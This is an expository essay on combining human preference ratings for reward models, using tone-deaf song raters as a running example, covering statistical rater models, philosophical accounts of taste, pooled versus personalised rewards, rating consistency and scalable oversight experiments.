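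Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three annotators at a time on five sets of multiple-choice questions. REALM ranked the annotators correctly on every set, for every mix of competence they tried. On the four sets with three or more options, it scored annotators who were right 90% of the time between 0.81 and 0.99. But on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics, it scored one such annotator at 0.28.

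The comparison between 0.28 and 0.9 slightly overstates the error, because the two numbers measure different things. The 0.9 is the share of answers the annotator gets right, while REALM's number is the weight w. With two options, an annotator with weight w gives the model's answer with probability w and otherwise guesses, so they are right w + (1 − w)/2 of the time if the model's predictions are perfect. A weight of 0.28 therefore implies 64% correct, and 90% correct would need a weight of 0.8, so REALM's estimate is still far too low.

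Pairwise preferences also have two options, so they have the same weakness. Suppose a rater chooses song A over similar rivals 70% of the time. She might be fully competent and the songs fairly close (w = 1, with a 70% chance of preferring A). Or A might be clearly better and she might guess on 60% of pairs (w = 0.4, which gives 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7). Her mistakes can't separate these cases, because with two options there is only one wrong answer. With five options they would help, because a guesser spreads her mistakes evenly while a competent rater mostly picks the plausible wrong answers. A developer can use such estimates to rank raters, but shouldn't read them as accuracies.

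*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) addresses the same ambiguity for chatbot users who occasionally choose between two responses. Cai and Li generate the responses with two models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often, and careless users should choose it about half the time. But a user who chooses it 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if it is the better response in 60% of comparisons, or attentive only 20% of the time, if it is always better. To distinguish these cases, Cai and Li need a separate estimate of how often the stronger model's response is better, which they suggest getting from experts' votes on a few tens of examples.

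They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each, using a reward model to produce the attentive choices. Removing the 20% of users who seemed least attentive raised the trained chatbot's win rate over its starting version by one to six percentage points. When both responses came from the same model, the win rate was 59% with or without removal, although removing users by their true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%. For song raters, the method would work only if the stronger generator won on the quality being measured. If it won on production instead, a rater with amusia could look highly attentive.

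### Deliberate raters who are wrong

A rater can fail by choosing carelessly or by choosing carefully on the wrong basis, and a single competence parameter can't always separate the two. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate parameter for each. The paper studies preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act from a rater's choices between two sequences of actions.

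The first number, β, measures deliberateness and works like b. At zero the rater chooses at random, and at high values she always picks the sequence she believes is better. The second, λ, measures knowledge. The rater acts on her own estimate of the true reward, which has random errors with standard deviation 1/λ. The woman with amusia who chose song A would have a high β, because she reliably picks the better-produced song, and a low λ if the developer wanted a judgment of tuning.

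Agnihotri and colleagues varied both numbers for simulated raters in two standard control problems. Raising either number brought the learned behaviour closer to optimal. Collecting more preferences also helped, even from a mediocre rater.

They suggest estimating β from the choices themselves, since more uniform choices imply a lower β. They think λ can hardly be estimated. Each rater has only one version of the reward for a given task, which gives a single observation for estimating how far such versions typically stray, so the estimate's variance could be infinite. They argue that a rough value is enough, because their algorithm still beat its competitors when they gave it the wrong λ. But their raters' errors point in random directions and would tend to cancel across many raters, which would not happen if most raters made the same error.

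### When most raters follow the same wrong cue

Suppose ten people judge which song in each pair is better sung. Three hear the tuning and always choose the better-tuned song. The other seven don't hear it and always choose the louder one. Loudness and tuning are unrelated, so the louder song is also better tuned in half the pairs.

The vote is 10–0 when the two cues agree and 7–3 for the louder song when they conflict, so the first step of Dawid–Skene always takes the louder song as the right answer. The second step compares the raters' votes with those answers, and further rounds change nothing.

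| Raters | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy on tuning | Weight of their votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three who hear the tuning | 50% | 100% | None |
| Seven who follow loudness | 100% | 50% | Very high |

The assumption about average accuracy holds, since the ten raters are right about tuning 65% of the time on average. The method fails because their errors aren't independent. If the seven had guessed at random, each would have disagreed with the others half the time, and with enough pairs the method would have identified the three who always agree. The Bradley–Terry model with a competence parameter fails in the same way. It gives the seven a high b and the three a b near zero, so its quality scores measure loudness.

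Weighting the votes can be worse than counting them equally. If a few of the pairs are matched for loudness, the seven have to guess on those pairs. A simple majority would then pick the better-tuned song about 86% of the time, counting half of the ties, because the three always vote for it. Once Dawid–Skene has reduced the weight of the three to zero, the weighted vote picks the better-tuned song only half the time.

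If loud songs tend to be worse sung, the estimates are even less accurate. When the better-tuned song is the louder one in only 30% of pairs, the three agree with the answers the method treats as correct 30% of the time. The method then gives their votes a negative weight, so each one counts as evidence for the other song. A developer who also used the estimates to decide whom to ask next would send more work to the seven.

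Huo and colleagues' test showed that real listeners follow loudness far less strictly. But the simulations in *REALM* show similar failures with less extreme raters. In one simulation, one annotator was right 90% of the time, two were right 10% of the time, and all three labelled every question. A model trained on Dawid–Skene's answers scored 19.4% on a set of four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. Training on the raw labels gave 44.9%, and REALM gave 56.6%.

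REALM probably withstood the wrong majority because it started from a language model that already had some knowledge relevant to the questions. But with one reliable annotator and nine who were right 10% of the time, its score on PIQA fell to 43.6%, worse than guessing. Ghiasvand and colleagues call these nine "near-random", although random answers to two-option questions would be right half the time. Any two of the nine agree with each other on 82% of questions. A reward model for music might start with less relevant knowledge than a language model answering questions about everyday physics.

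The three raters always agree with each other, as do the seven, and the two groups agree half the time. A statistician could tell from the votes that there are two groups, but not which one hears the tuning.

### Adding gold items

Gold items can supply the missing information if each is a pair that differs only in tuning, so raters can't use loudness to choose. On 20 such pairs, the three raters would get all 20 right, while the seven would be guessing and would average ten. A guesser has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right.

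The developer should estimate competence from the gold items alone and then use those estimates to weight the votes on ordinary pairs. If the 20 gold items are instead combined with 980 ordinary pairs in one Dawid–Skene calculation, with the gold answers fixed in advance, they are too few to change the result. The seven still match the inferred answer on all 980 ordinary pairs and on about ten gold items, for an estimated accuracy of 99%. The three match on 490 ordinary pairs and all 20 gold items, for an estimated accuracy of 51%.

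Hiding questions with known answers among ordinary work is a perceptual test, so it has the same limits as screening raters in advance. Cai and Li add that a company can't do this in a product in everyday use, because people bring their own prompts.

### Letting competence vary

A second repair is to drop the assumption that each rater has a single level of competence. GLAD, a model that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes as an extension of Dawid–Skene, combines the rater's ability with how easy the item is:

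P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

Under GLAD, a rater with an ability of 2 would be right 95% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1.5, and 55% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.1. So missing a 10-cent error would hardly lower her estimated ability, while missing a 100-cent error would lower it a lot. This suits pitch perception well, but GLAD also estimates ability from agreement, so it doesn't solve the problem of the ten raters. It could treat the 7–3 pairs as harder than the 10–0 pairs and still give the seven higher ability estimates.

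Competence can also vary by the quality being judged. One version of REALM gives each annotator a separate weight for each kind of question. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three annotators who were each reliable on one of three question sets, and gave the model the set each question came from. In the best case, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 60.4%.

Pairs of songs don't come labelled by the quality they test, so the developer would have to ask about tuning and production separately. This may help indirectly, because some of the seven might realise they can't tell when asked only about tuning and start guessing, and Dawid–Skene handles guessers well. Others might keep choosing the louder song because it sounds better to them in every respect.

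If software can measure the relevant qualities, the developer can avoid relying on agreement. For each rater, the model would be

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t × tuning difference + l × loudness difference)))

where t and l show how much that rater's choices depend on each quality. The three would have a high t and an l near zero, and the seven the reverse, however many people were in each group. Liu and colleagues describe personalised reward models built on a similar principle. Each rater needs enough votes to estimate two numbers instead of one, and the approach works only for qualities that someone has thought to measure. Even then, a low t can't show whether a rater fails to hear the tuning or doesn't mind it.

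### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose a rule that can overturn a majority without gold items or a record of past votes. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect most others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect many people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted on average, so the rule picks it.

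The same reasoning could rescue the three listeners. Suppose all ten hear a pair in which song A is louder and song B is better tuned, and the question is which singer is in tune. The seven choose A and predict that 90% of people will do the same. The three choose B, but know from experience that many listeners miss such faults, so they predict 70% for A. The average prediction for A is

(7 × 90% + 3 × 70%) / 10 = 84%

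Only 70% actually choose A. Song B gets 30%, against a prediction of 16%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer.

The rule depends on what people believe about each other. If the three assume that everyone hears what they hear, and predict only 10% for A, the average prediction for A falls to 66%. Its actual share, 70%, is higher, so the rule picks A, the wrong answer. If the seven aren't very sure of themselves and predict 70% for A, B wins only if the three predict more than 70% for A. The method's theory assumes that people reason consistently from shared background beliefs and differ only in their evidence, and that they report their views honestly. Listeners who don't know that others hear pitch differently may not meet the first condition.

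Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on groups including dermatologists who judged whether skin lesions were malignant and people who estimated the prices of artworks. Across all the questions, it made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. Every question had a correct answer that the researchers could look up.

"Which singer is in tune?" also has a correct answer, but "Which song is better?" may not. For the second question, the rule would favour any minority who knew that most people disagreed with them. It would favour the three who hear the tuning, but also three people who like flat singing and know that their taste is unusual.

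## Deciding whose judgment counts when inability and taste both cause disagreement

A statistical method can pick out three listeners who disagree with the other seven, but it can't show whether a developer should follow them. The three may hear a flat voice that the others miss, in which case they know something the others don't, or they may simply like flat singing, which is a taste like anyone else's. Philosophers have argued about how to treat these two kinds of disagreement since the eighteenth century, often using wine and poetry as examples.

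### Hume's qualified critics

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), starts from two common beliefs that seem to conflict. One is that beauty exists in the mind of the person who feels it, so nobody's feeling can be wrong. The other is that it would seem absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. Hume reconciles them by arguing that people are built to enjoy roughly the same things, but their faculties often work badly. A man with a fever doesn't trust his palate to judge flavours. Similarly, if a person with defective taste dislikes a poem, that may not be evidence against the poem.

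Hume illustrates good taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen try wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one tastes leather and the other iron, and people laugh at them. When the cask is empty, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

The key proves that the kinsmen could taste something the others missed, but not that the leather made the wine worse, since someone else might have tasted the leather and liked it. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, points out that the story lacks this link between noticing a flavour and judging quality.

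Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics with five qualifications: delicacy of taste (the ability to notice small qualities in a mixture), practice, experience of comparing works, freedom from prejudice, and good sense. The woman with amusia who chose song A would lack delicacy, at least for tuning, and an untrained listener would lack practice. The record producer who heard the flat voice and didn't mind it could have all five qualifications.

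Hume expects qualified critics to disagree sometimes. One is very sensitive to blemishes, while another "pardons twenty absurdities and defects for one elevated or pathetic stroke". He calls such differences blameless and thinks no standard can settle them. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2024) goes further and argues that the critics' joint verdict sets the standard because it includes these differences, not because the critics agree.

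The essay also contains a practical test for telling inability from taste. The tester presents a strong form of a fault on its own, then a weaker form within a whole work. Someone who objects to the strong form but doesn't react to the weak one has probably missed the weak one. With songs, a developer could play a solo voice that is 200 cents flat and then a full arrangement with the voice 50 cents flat. This should work for many untrained listeners. But someone with severe amusia might not object even to the solo voice, and the producer might not either, so the developer would still need a discrimination test to tell them apart.

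Hume assumes that we know which state of the senses is healthy. That is easy to judge with a fever but much harder with androstenone, since people who can smell it enjoy some pork less. Hume admits that a very delicate palate can be a nuisance to its owner and his friends.

### Mill's experienced judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill counts only the judgments of people who have experienced both of the pleasures being compared. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel they ought to, Mill considers it more valuable. If they disagree, the majority among them decides. Mill discounts a fool's opinion on whether it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, because the fool knows only his own side of the question.

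By this test, the producer's vote for song A counts in full because he can enjoy both good tuning and full production. The woman with amusia can enjoy only the production, so Mill wouldn't count her as a competent judge between the two. But his test doesn't show which song would please her, because a pleasure that is more valuable to people who can feel it can be worth nothing to someone who can't.

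One objection to Mill is that many people who know both pleasures choose the lower one. He replies that some give in to temptation and that others had already lost the capacity for the higher pleasure. This makes his claim hard to refute, since a defender can say the same of anyone who makes the "wrong" choice. The argument about lost capacity can also disqualify experts. Hume observes that inferior work gives pain to people used to the best, and a wine expert who can no longer enjoy a cheap bottle isn't equally capable of both pleasures.

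### Can we identify good critics without already knowing what is good?

Kivy (1967), in *Hume's Standard of Taste*, sets out the best-known objection to Hume. On Hume's account, good art is whatever good critics approve of, and good critics are people with the five qualifications. This account is circular if we recognise those people by their approval of good art.

Kivy thinks the objection succeeds against practice and comparison, because we would need to know what is beautiful before we could say whether a critic had practised on it. He thinks it fails against the other three qualifications, because people also show fairness and good sense outside art, and he argues that delicacy of taste tends to go with emotional sensitivity in general.

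Windsor doubts the last point. Hume recommended cultivating taste as a remedy for overly sensitive emotions, which suggests that having one doesn't guarantee having the other. Windsor's own solution is the test of time. Homer pleased people in ancient Athens and still did in eighteenth-century London, so we can identify some good works without asking critics. We can then draw general rules from those works and see who notices when a new work breaks one.

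AI-generated songs are too recent to have passed any test of time. That test can be unclear even after centuries, since Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-1600s until the early 1900s. Rules taken from older music can help, but they depend on style. Windsor's example is an oversized hand, which is a flaw in a Caravaggio but might not be one in a cubist painting. A flat note may be a mistake in a hymn but deliberate in a blues song.

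Developers can test whether a listener hears tuning accurately without first deciding which songs are good. A listener who picks the mistuned version of a recording ten times out of ten has shown good pitch perception. But selection becomes circular when developers choose judges of overall quality by how closely those judges agree with existing experts, as *SongBench* partly did.

Kivy also objects that "good sense" is partly a term of praise. Two people who disagree about a poem can also disagree about which critics have good sense. A developer has the same problem when deciding whether a conservatory degree or ten years of producing hip-hop makes someone an expert on a song, and a hearing test can't settle it.

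### Why should an ordinary listener care what critics like?

Suppose we could identify the ideal critics. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson asks why someone who isn't one of them should care about their verdict if she already enjoys what she listens to. He answers that people who can fully appreciate the works that have lasted are a good guide to which other works offer the most rewarding experiences, and that she has a reason to want those experiences. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste*, an essay that builds on his work, treats a standard of taste as a way to predict what will please us most.

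This gives a listener a reason to follow critics only if she can come to enjoy what they enjoy. Hume thought that many people with a faint perception of beauty can still enjoy a fine detail once someone points it out. That may well be true of the untrained rater who missed the flat voice, but it is probably not true of the woman with amusia, since lessons may not help her. Even people who can learn may enjoy the critics' choices less at first, since untrained wine drinkers in blind tastings liked expensive wines slightly less than cheaper ones.

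Levinson also raised the problem that people who do try to become ideal critics might lose the individual taste that makes them who they are. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* argues that his solutions fail but that the problem may not be real.

A more sceptical view is that critics agree mainly because they had similar educations. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made the classic case for this in *Distinction* (1979), which drew on surveys of French people in the 1960s. In those surveys, Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* was most popular with highly educated people and *The Blue Danube* with less educated ones. Hume unintentionally gave another example in his essay when he called it as absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby with Milton. Critics today generally put Bunyan at least as high as Addison.

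Social training and real skill can occur together, since a music course can teach people both to hear small pitch errors and to mind them. Discrimination tests could help separate the two effects, as with wine courses.

### Pleasing the people who will listen

Most people who pay for a music generator aren't trying to become better critics. On one view, the product should please them as they are, so the raters should resemble the users, including in what they can't hear. Barreto and colleagues similarly argue that the starting assumption of pooled reward models is reasonable only if the raters represent the target users. Listeners who have passed a pitch test often don't represent the users of a music generator.

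But the user may not be the audience. If the woman with amusia generates a song for her sister's wedding, she wants the guests to enjoy it, and some of them will hear that the singer is flat. Hume likewise says that a critic has to judge a speech from the position of the audience the speaker was addressing.

Fixing a fault doesn't hurt people who can't hear it. If software retuned the voice in song A and left the production alone, the song would sound the same to listeners who can't hear the tuning and better to many others. The two groups conflict only when improving the tuning worsens something everyone can hear, as it does in song B. So before deciding whose judgment should count, a developer should check whether a song can be both in tune and fully produced.

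If the conflict remains, the right judges depend on what the developer wants to know.

| Question | Suitable judges | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the voice out of tune? | People who have passed a test of tuning | Check it against measured pitch or further blind trials |
| Will listeners enjoy the song? | A random sample of the intended audience, screened only for attention | Treat it as a fact about the audience |
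| Is it a good song of its kind? | People from several backgrounds who know the style and can hear the relevant qualities | Report the range of verdicts |

If three out of 100 listeners each pick out the flat version in 20 trials out of 20, the fault is audible, even if the other 97 can only guess. But if the question is how many people will enjoy the song, those three are only 3% of the listeners. A rating form that asks only "Which song is better?" leaves each rater to decide which question to answer.

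### One set of listeners, several winners

Suppose a developer can release song A (flat, with full production), song B (in tune, with thin production) or song D, a compromise that is slightly flat, with fairly full production. A hundred people from the intended audience score their enjoyment from 0 to 10.

| Listeners | Song A | Song B | Song D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who can't hear the tuning | 8 | 5 | 6 |
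| 40 who hear it and mind | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 who hear it and don't mind | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Average of all 100 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

A single pooled score chooses song A. It also wins on votes, beating each of the other songs 60–40.

Pooling votes can hide how divided people are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained a reward model on the majority verdicts of people who had compared chatbot responses. On new pairs, the model gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of being preferred when annotators agreed, and 80% when they were divided. Training on every individual vote lowered both figures to about 66–67% but still didn't separate the two kinds of pair. A model trained to predict a range of scores for each response separated them better.

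The developer could instead predict scores for two groups separately, as *AudioEval* did for experts and non-experts. The 50 people who hear the tuning give song B the highest average, 6.4, followed by song D at 5.2 and song A at 4.2. Song A has the highest average among the others. The developer still has to decide which prediction to use, but can at least see that the groups disagree.

A mixture model groups raters using only their votes. Here it would find two groups, because the ten people who don't mind the tuning rank the songs A, D, B, exactly like the 50 who can't hear it. The producer and the woman with amusia would be in the same group. That does no harm if the developer wants to predict which song they will choose, but relying on these groups to choose people to check for flat singing would be a serious mistake.

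Some mixture models don't separate people at all. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, train a reward model for robot movements using votes from annotators who apply different criteria. It has four component models, and a further network sets their weights:

reward = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + g₃r₃ + g₄r₄

Each r is one component's score and each g is its weight. The weights depend on the movement and not on the judge, so each movement gets a single score that applies to everybody. The method had the best average results on all three groups of tasks in the tests, though it wasn't the best on every task. It may therefore handle conflicting votes better, but it would still produce a single winner if used on these songs.

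Barreto and colleagues adapt the reward model to each person. They use everyone's votes to learn a set of features that people care about. For a new user, they keep those features fixed and estimate only how much weight that person gives to each one, which takes a few of the user's own choices. For the three songs, a simplified version would be

reward for this person = a × tuning + b × fullness

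The woman with amusia would have an *a* near zero, and so might the producer. The model can't identify the reason, but choosing a song they will enjoy doesn't require it. With a good estimate for everyone, 60 people would get song A and 40 would get song B.

Individual models help because they let the developer choose a song after finding out who is listening. If the developer always plays song A, 60% of people hear whichever of the two songs they prefer. If the developer plays A to a random 60% and B to the rest, only 52% do (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). With individual models, everyone does. But these models need data on each user, and they can't help when a whole audience has to hear the same song, as in a film. Barreto and colleagues also show that when people mostly agree, a model that ignores individual differences may need less data to do equally well.

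A max-min objective picks the option with the highest score from its least satisfied group. The lowest group scores are 3 for song A, 4 for song B and 5 for song D, so song D wins, although it is nobody's favourite and has the lowest average.

| Method | Choice | Average enjoyment | Lowest group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled score | A | 6.1 | 3 |
| Score from people who hear the tuning | B | 5.7 | 4 |
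| Mixture by rater, or individual models | A for 60 people, B for 40 | 7.7 | 7 |
| Max-min | D | 5.6 | 5 |

Max-min protects small groups, but it can give one person control. Suppose another listener, who dislikes most music, joins and gives song A a 1, song B a 3 and song D a 2. If she counts as a group of her own, song B wins. A developer who uses this method has to decide how small a group can be and make sure a low score means the same thing from everyone.

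### Checking whether the scores mean anything

All these calculations depend on a score of 8 reflecting a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check this before choosing how to combine ratings. Adapting a model to a person's preferences is pointless if the person has none on the subject. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly related to their answers months later.

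They sort responses into four categories, which call for different treatment:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that a person makes up on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information, but a better question might get a steadier answer.
- A measurement artifact comes from a problem such as misreading the scale. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
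- A genuine preference belongs in the training data even if few people share it.

In the PRISM chatbot ratings, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's score for identical content had changed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These labels are the researchers' interpretation. Because they chose cases in which the scores had changed, the counts don't show how common each type is among ratings in general.

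PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The team compared ratings for three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

PluriHarms also reports that removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. In the simulation behind this figure, described in an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators, counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful", and compared the majority verdicts from all annotators with those from each half. The verdict flipped for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half.

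It isn't clear how these counts produce 18.6%. If the percentage refers to the 17 prompts alone, there were about 91 prompts. If it combines both counts, there were about 150, and removing the inconsistent half flipped only about 11% of them. According to the paper's abstract, filtering also shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points, but 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one of two equal halves moves the overall average by half the gap, or 6.6 points.

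The measure of inconsistency is a bigger concern. Ghafouri and colleagues take all of a person's ratings on one theme, such as cruelty to animals, and calculate

inconsistency = variance of ratings within the theme / expected variance of a random selection of that person's ratings

Suppose two people rate the same five prompts about animals. One gives 90, 90, 85, 95 and 90. The other gives 20, 90, 30, 85 and 25, because she thinks three of the prompts are harmless questions. If a random selection of either person's ratings has a variance of 900, dividing the variance of these five ratings by 900 gives the first person a score of 0.01 and the second a score of 1.3. The second score is worse than random, even though she might give exactly the same ratings a week later.

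This could affect the result, because people with high inconsistency scores also tended to give lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65). The filter may have removed people who answered carelessly. It may also have removed people who distinguish between dangerous and innocent prompts on the same subject, and their more permissive view of harm. The data can't separate these explanations, since nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

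Their general argument doesn't depend on the 18.6%. They recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and letting raters answer "unsure" without penalty. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeated items would help show whether the woman who rated the animal prompts is careless, but not whether a rater can hear the tuning.

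### When filtering removes a view

Filtering out raters removes error if they failed a task that has a correct answer and is relevant to the question. If the question is "Which singer is in tune?", dropping the 50 people who can't hear the tuning removes guesses and votes based on production.

If the question is "Which song will this audience enjoy?", dropping the same people introduces an error, because they correctly reported how much they enjoyed each song. The winner changes from song A to song B, which lowers average enjoyment from 6.1 to 5.7 across the whole audience and from 8 to 5 among the 50 people whose scores the developer discarded.

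The ten people who hear the tuning and don't mind it are the easiest to exclude wrongly, because they disagree with the other 40 discriminators even though they pass every perceptual test. Without them, song B's average among discriminators rises from 6.4 to 7, and everyone left on the panel ranks the songs in the same order. The panel looks more reliable, but the developer no longer knows that a fifth of the discriminators prefer song A.

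It is often hard to tell afterwards whether a filter removed disagreement caused by inability or by taste. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements in their chatbot data involve individual preferences, such as how much detail people want, or different readings of an unclear prompt. They inferred these causes by reading the prompts and responses. One example pairs a simpler explanation of Schrödinger's cat with a more technical one. Someone who chose the simpler one may like plain writing, or may not have understood the technical one well enough to judge it. The researchers' "complexity" category covers both reasons.

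Checking a panel's demographics won't necessarily reveal that filtering has removed a viewpoint. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits explained little or none of the variation in annotators' inconsistency. A filter based on inconsistency could therefore remove many people with permissive opinions about harm while leaving the mix of ages and political views almost unchanged. A developer can check for this by comparing the opinions of the annotators it keeps and removes.

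Perceptual tests can exclude one group much more than another. Among people of northern European descent, a colour-vision test would exclude about 16 men for every woman. Excluding them is reasonable for a panel judging whether skin tones look natural, but not for one judging composition. It is fairer to exclude people from particular questions than from the whole panel, so for the woman with amusia, the developer would leave out only her answers about tuning.

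The same approach could work for ratings of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues note that annotators may lack the knowledge to judge technical requests about reactors or software. But how much risk is acceptable depends partly on values, so a single harm score mixes technical judgments with value judgments. A developer could instead ask two separate questions: "Would these instructions work?" and "If they did, should the system provide them?" Specialists could check the answers to the first question to see which annotators can judge it. Annotators who got it wrong could still have their answers to the second question counted.

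## Overseeing AI whose work the raters cannot judge unaided

Specialists can check instructions for sabotaging a reactor, but as AI systems take on harder work, fewer people can check it. A non-specialist choosing between two AI-written research plans is in much the same position as the woman with amusia who chose song A, and who could hear that the production was full but not that the voice was flat. The non-specialist can see that one plan reads clearly and has tidy charts, but not that its main experiment can't answer the question. Both will give an answer, and no one can tell from the answer alone what it was based on.

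Scalable oversight is the field that studies how people can supervise AI work they couldn't judge unaided. Its methods should keep working as the AI improves.

### Sandwiching

It is hard to test an oversight method on work that nobody can judge, because nobody can tell whether the method succeeded. Ajeya Cotra, in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way round this in 2021, which she called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than one group of people and worse than another. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out how such an experiment runs:

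1. The non-experts try to get the model to do the task well. They may use any tools they like, including the model, but no help from the experts, not even things the experts have already written.
2. They stop when they are convinced that the model is doing the task properly.
3. The experts compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision.
4. The researchers revise the oversight method and run the experiment again.

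The goal is a method that works the first time, without the third step, because there may be no experts to check future systems.

Bowman and colleagues tested a simple version of this kind of oversight, in which people could chat with an unreliable AI assistant. One group answered specialist exam questions, and the other had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words. With the assistant, people beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 percentage points and the assistant's by about ten. The researchers excluded one of the five participants in each group for doing far better than the rest without help (84% against 57% on the exam questions). That was reasonable, since the test was meant for people who couldn't already do the task, but it left four people per task.

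Commenters on Cotra's post doubted that this would solve the underlying problem. One compared the problem to that of a business owner who knows what she wants but not the law, and a lawyer who knows the law but not what she wants. People have had that problem for centuries, and the commenter thought it still had no good solution.

A music version would need a generator that can sing in tune but often doesn't. The experts would be listeners who nearly always hear a 50-cent error. The non-experts would form two groups, one of untrained listeners who score near chance at 50 cents and one of people with amusia. Each non-expert would judge 200 pairs that differ only in the tuning of the voice, half of them with some form of help. The researchers would then train one copy of the generator on each group's votes, and the experts would compare the copies' songs without knowing which was which. For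 the votes themselves, a useful measure is

share of gap closed = (assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

If the non-experts get 50% right unaided and 86% with help, and the experts get 95%, the help closes 80% of the gap. The researchers should report this separately for the two groups, since help could work for one and fail for the other. They should also include pairs like songs A and B, because someone might learn to spot a flat voice and still give it too little weight.

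*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a similar comparison for software. The non-experts are users who know roughly what program they want but can't fully specify it or check the result. The comparison measures how close they come to what expert supervision would achieve.

### What a pitch display can replace

The simplest help for these listeners would be a pitch display, which draws the sung melody as a line across a grid of notes. Software measures the frequency of each note and converts the error to cents:

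error = 1,200 × log₂(frequency sung / frequency intended)

If the singer should reach 440 Hz and produces 427.5 Hz, the error is −50 cents. A person with amusia can't hear that the voice is flat, but she can tell from that number as well as anyone, so for this question the measurement replaces the perception she lacks.

The display doesn't show how much worse the error makes the song. Singers often slide into notes or add vibrato for effect. She needs a rule for turning measurements into a judgment of quality, and she can't get one from her own experience.

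A rater with amusia could predict how experts would score a short, unaccompanied tune if others gave her computer measurements of the singing errors and a formula for turning them into scores. In the "Happy Birthday" study, such measurements predicted the experts' scores closely, with a correlation of about 0.9. But the formula comes from fitting the measurements to experts' scores, so she would be passing on the judgment of people who can hear the errors. In a sandwiching experiment, this would count as help from the experts. The formula might also fail for a style of singing that those experts never scored.

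An untrained listener can instead use the display to find the fault and replay that bar, and she may start to hear it. After enough practice she might not need the display.

### AI models as judges

A developer could also replace the listener with an AI model that takes audio as input. Researchers usually validate such judges by checking how well their scores correlate with experts' scores. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, October 2026) examined what explains those correlations. It tested five openly available judges on all 2,748 clips of MusicEval, which people from conservatories had scored for musical quality and for match to the prompt.

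In one test, the judge received a clip that a different generator had made from the same prompt, in place of the original. The test checked whether the judge's score followed the experts' rating of the replacement or of the original. In another test, the judge chose the better of two clips, then chose again with their order reversed.

| Judge | Correlation with experts on quality | Weight on the clip played | Weight on the clip replaced | Picks the same position in both orders |
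|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 69% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 78% |
| Music Flamingo | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 99% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 25% |

All five AI judges' ratings of how well a clip matched its prompt clearly depended on the clip they received, but for quality ratings this was true only of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni. The other three still made some use of the sound, since removing the audio lowered every judge's agreement with the experts.

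The four smaller judges mostly chose by position. Music Flamingo picked the second clip in 99% of pairs, much like the rater who kept clicking the left-hand button. Reversing the order of the clips exposes this bias, but repeating the question in the same order wouldn't, because the judges give identical scores each time. Reversing the order also recovers some information, because Music Flamingo's confidence in the second clip varied. Its preference, averaged over both orders, agreed with the experts on 66% of pairs.

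Across all the clips, a single expert's scores correlate at 0.61 with the average of the other experts' scores, about twice the best AI judge's 0.31. But much of the expert's advantage comes from telling good generators from bad ones. Among clips from the same generator, the correlation is only 0.25 for a single expert and 0.30 for Qwen3-Omni.

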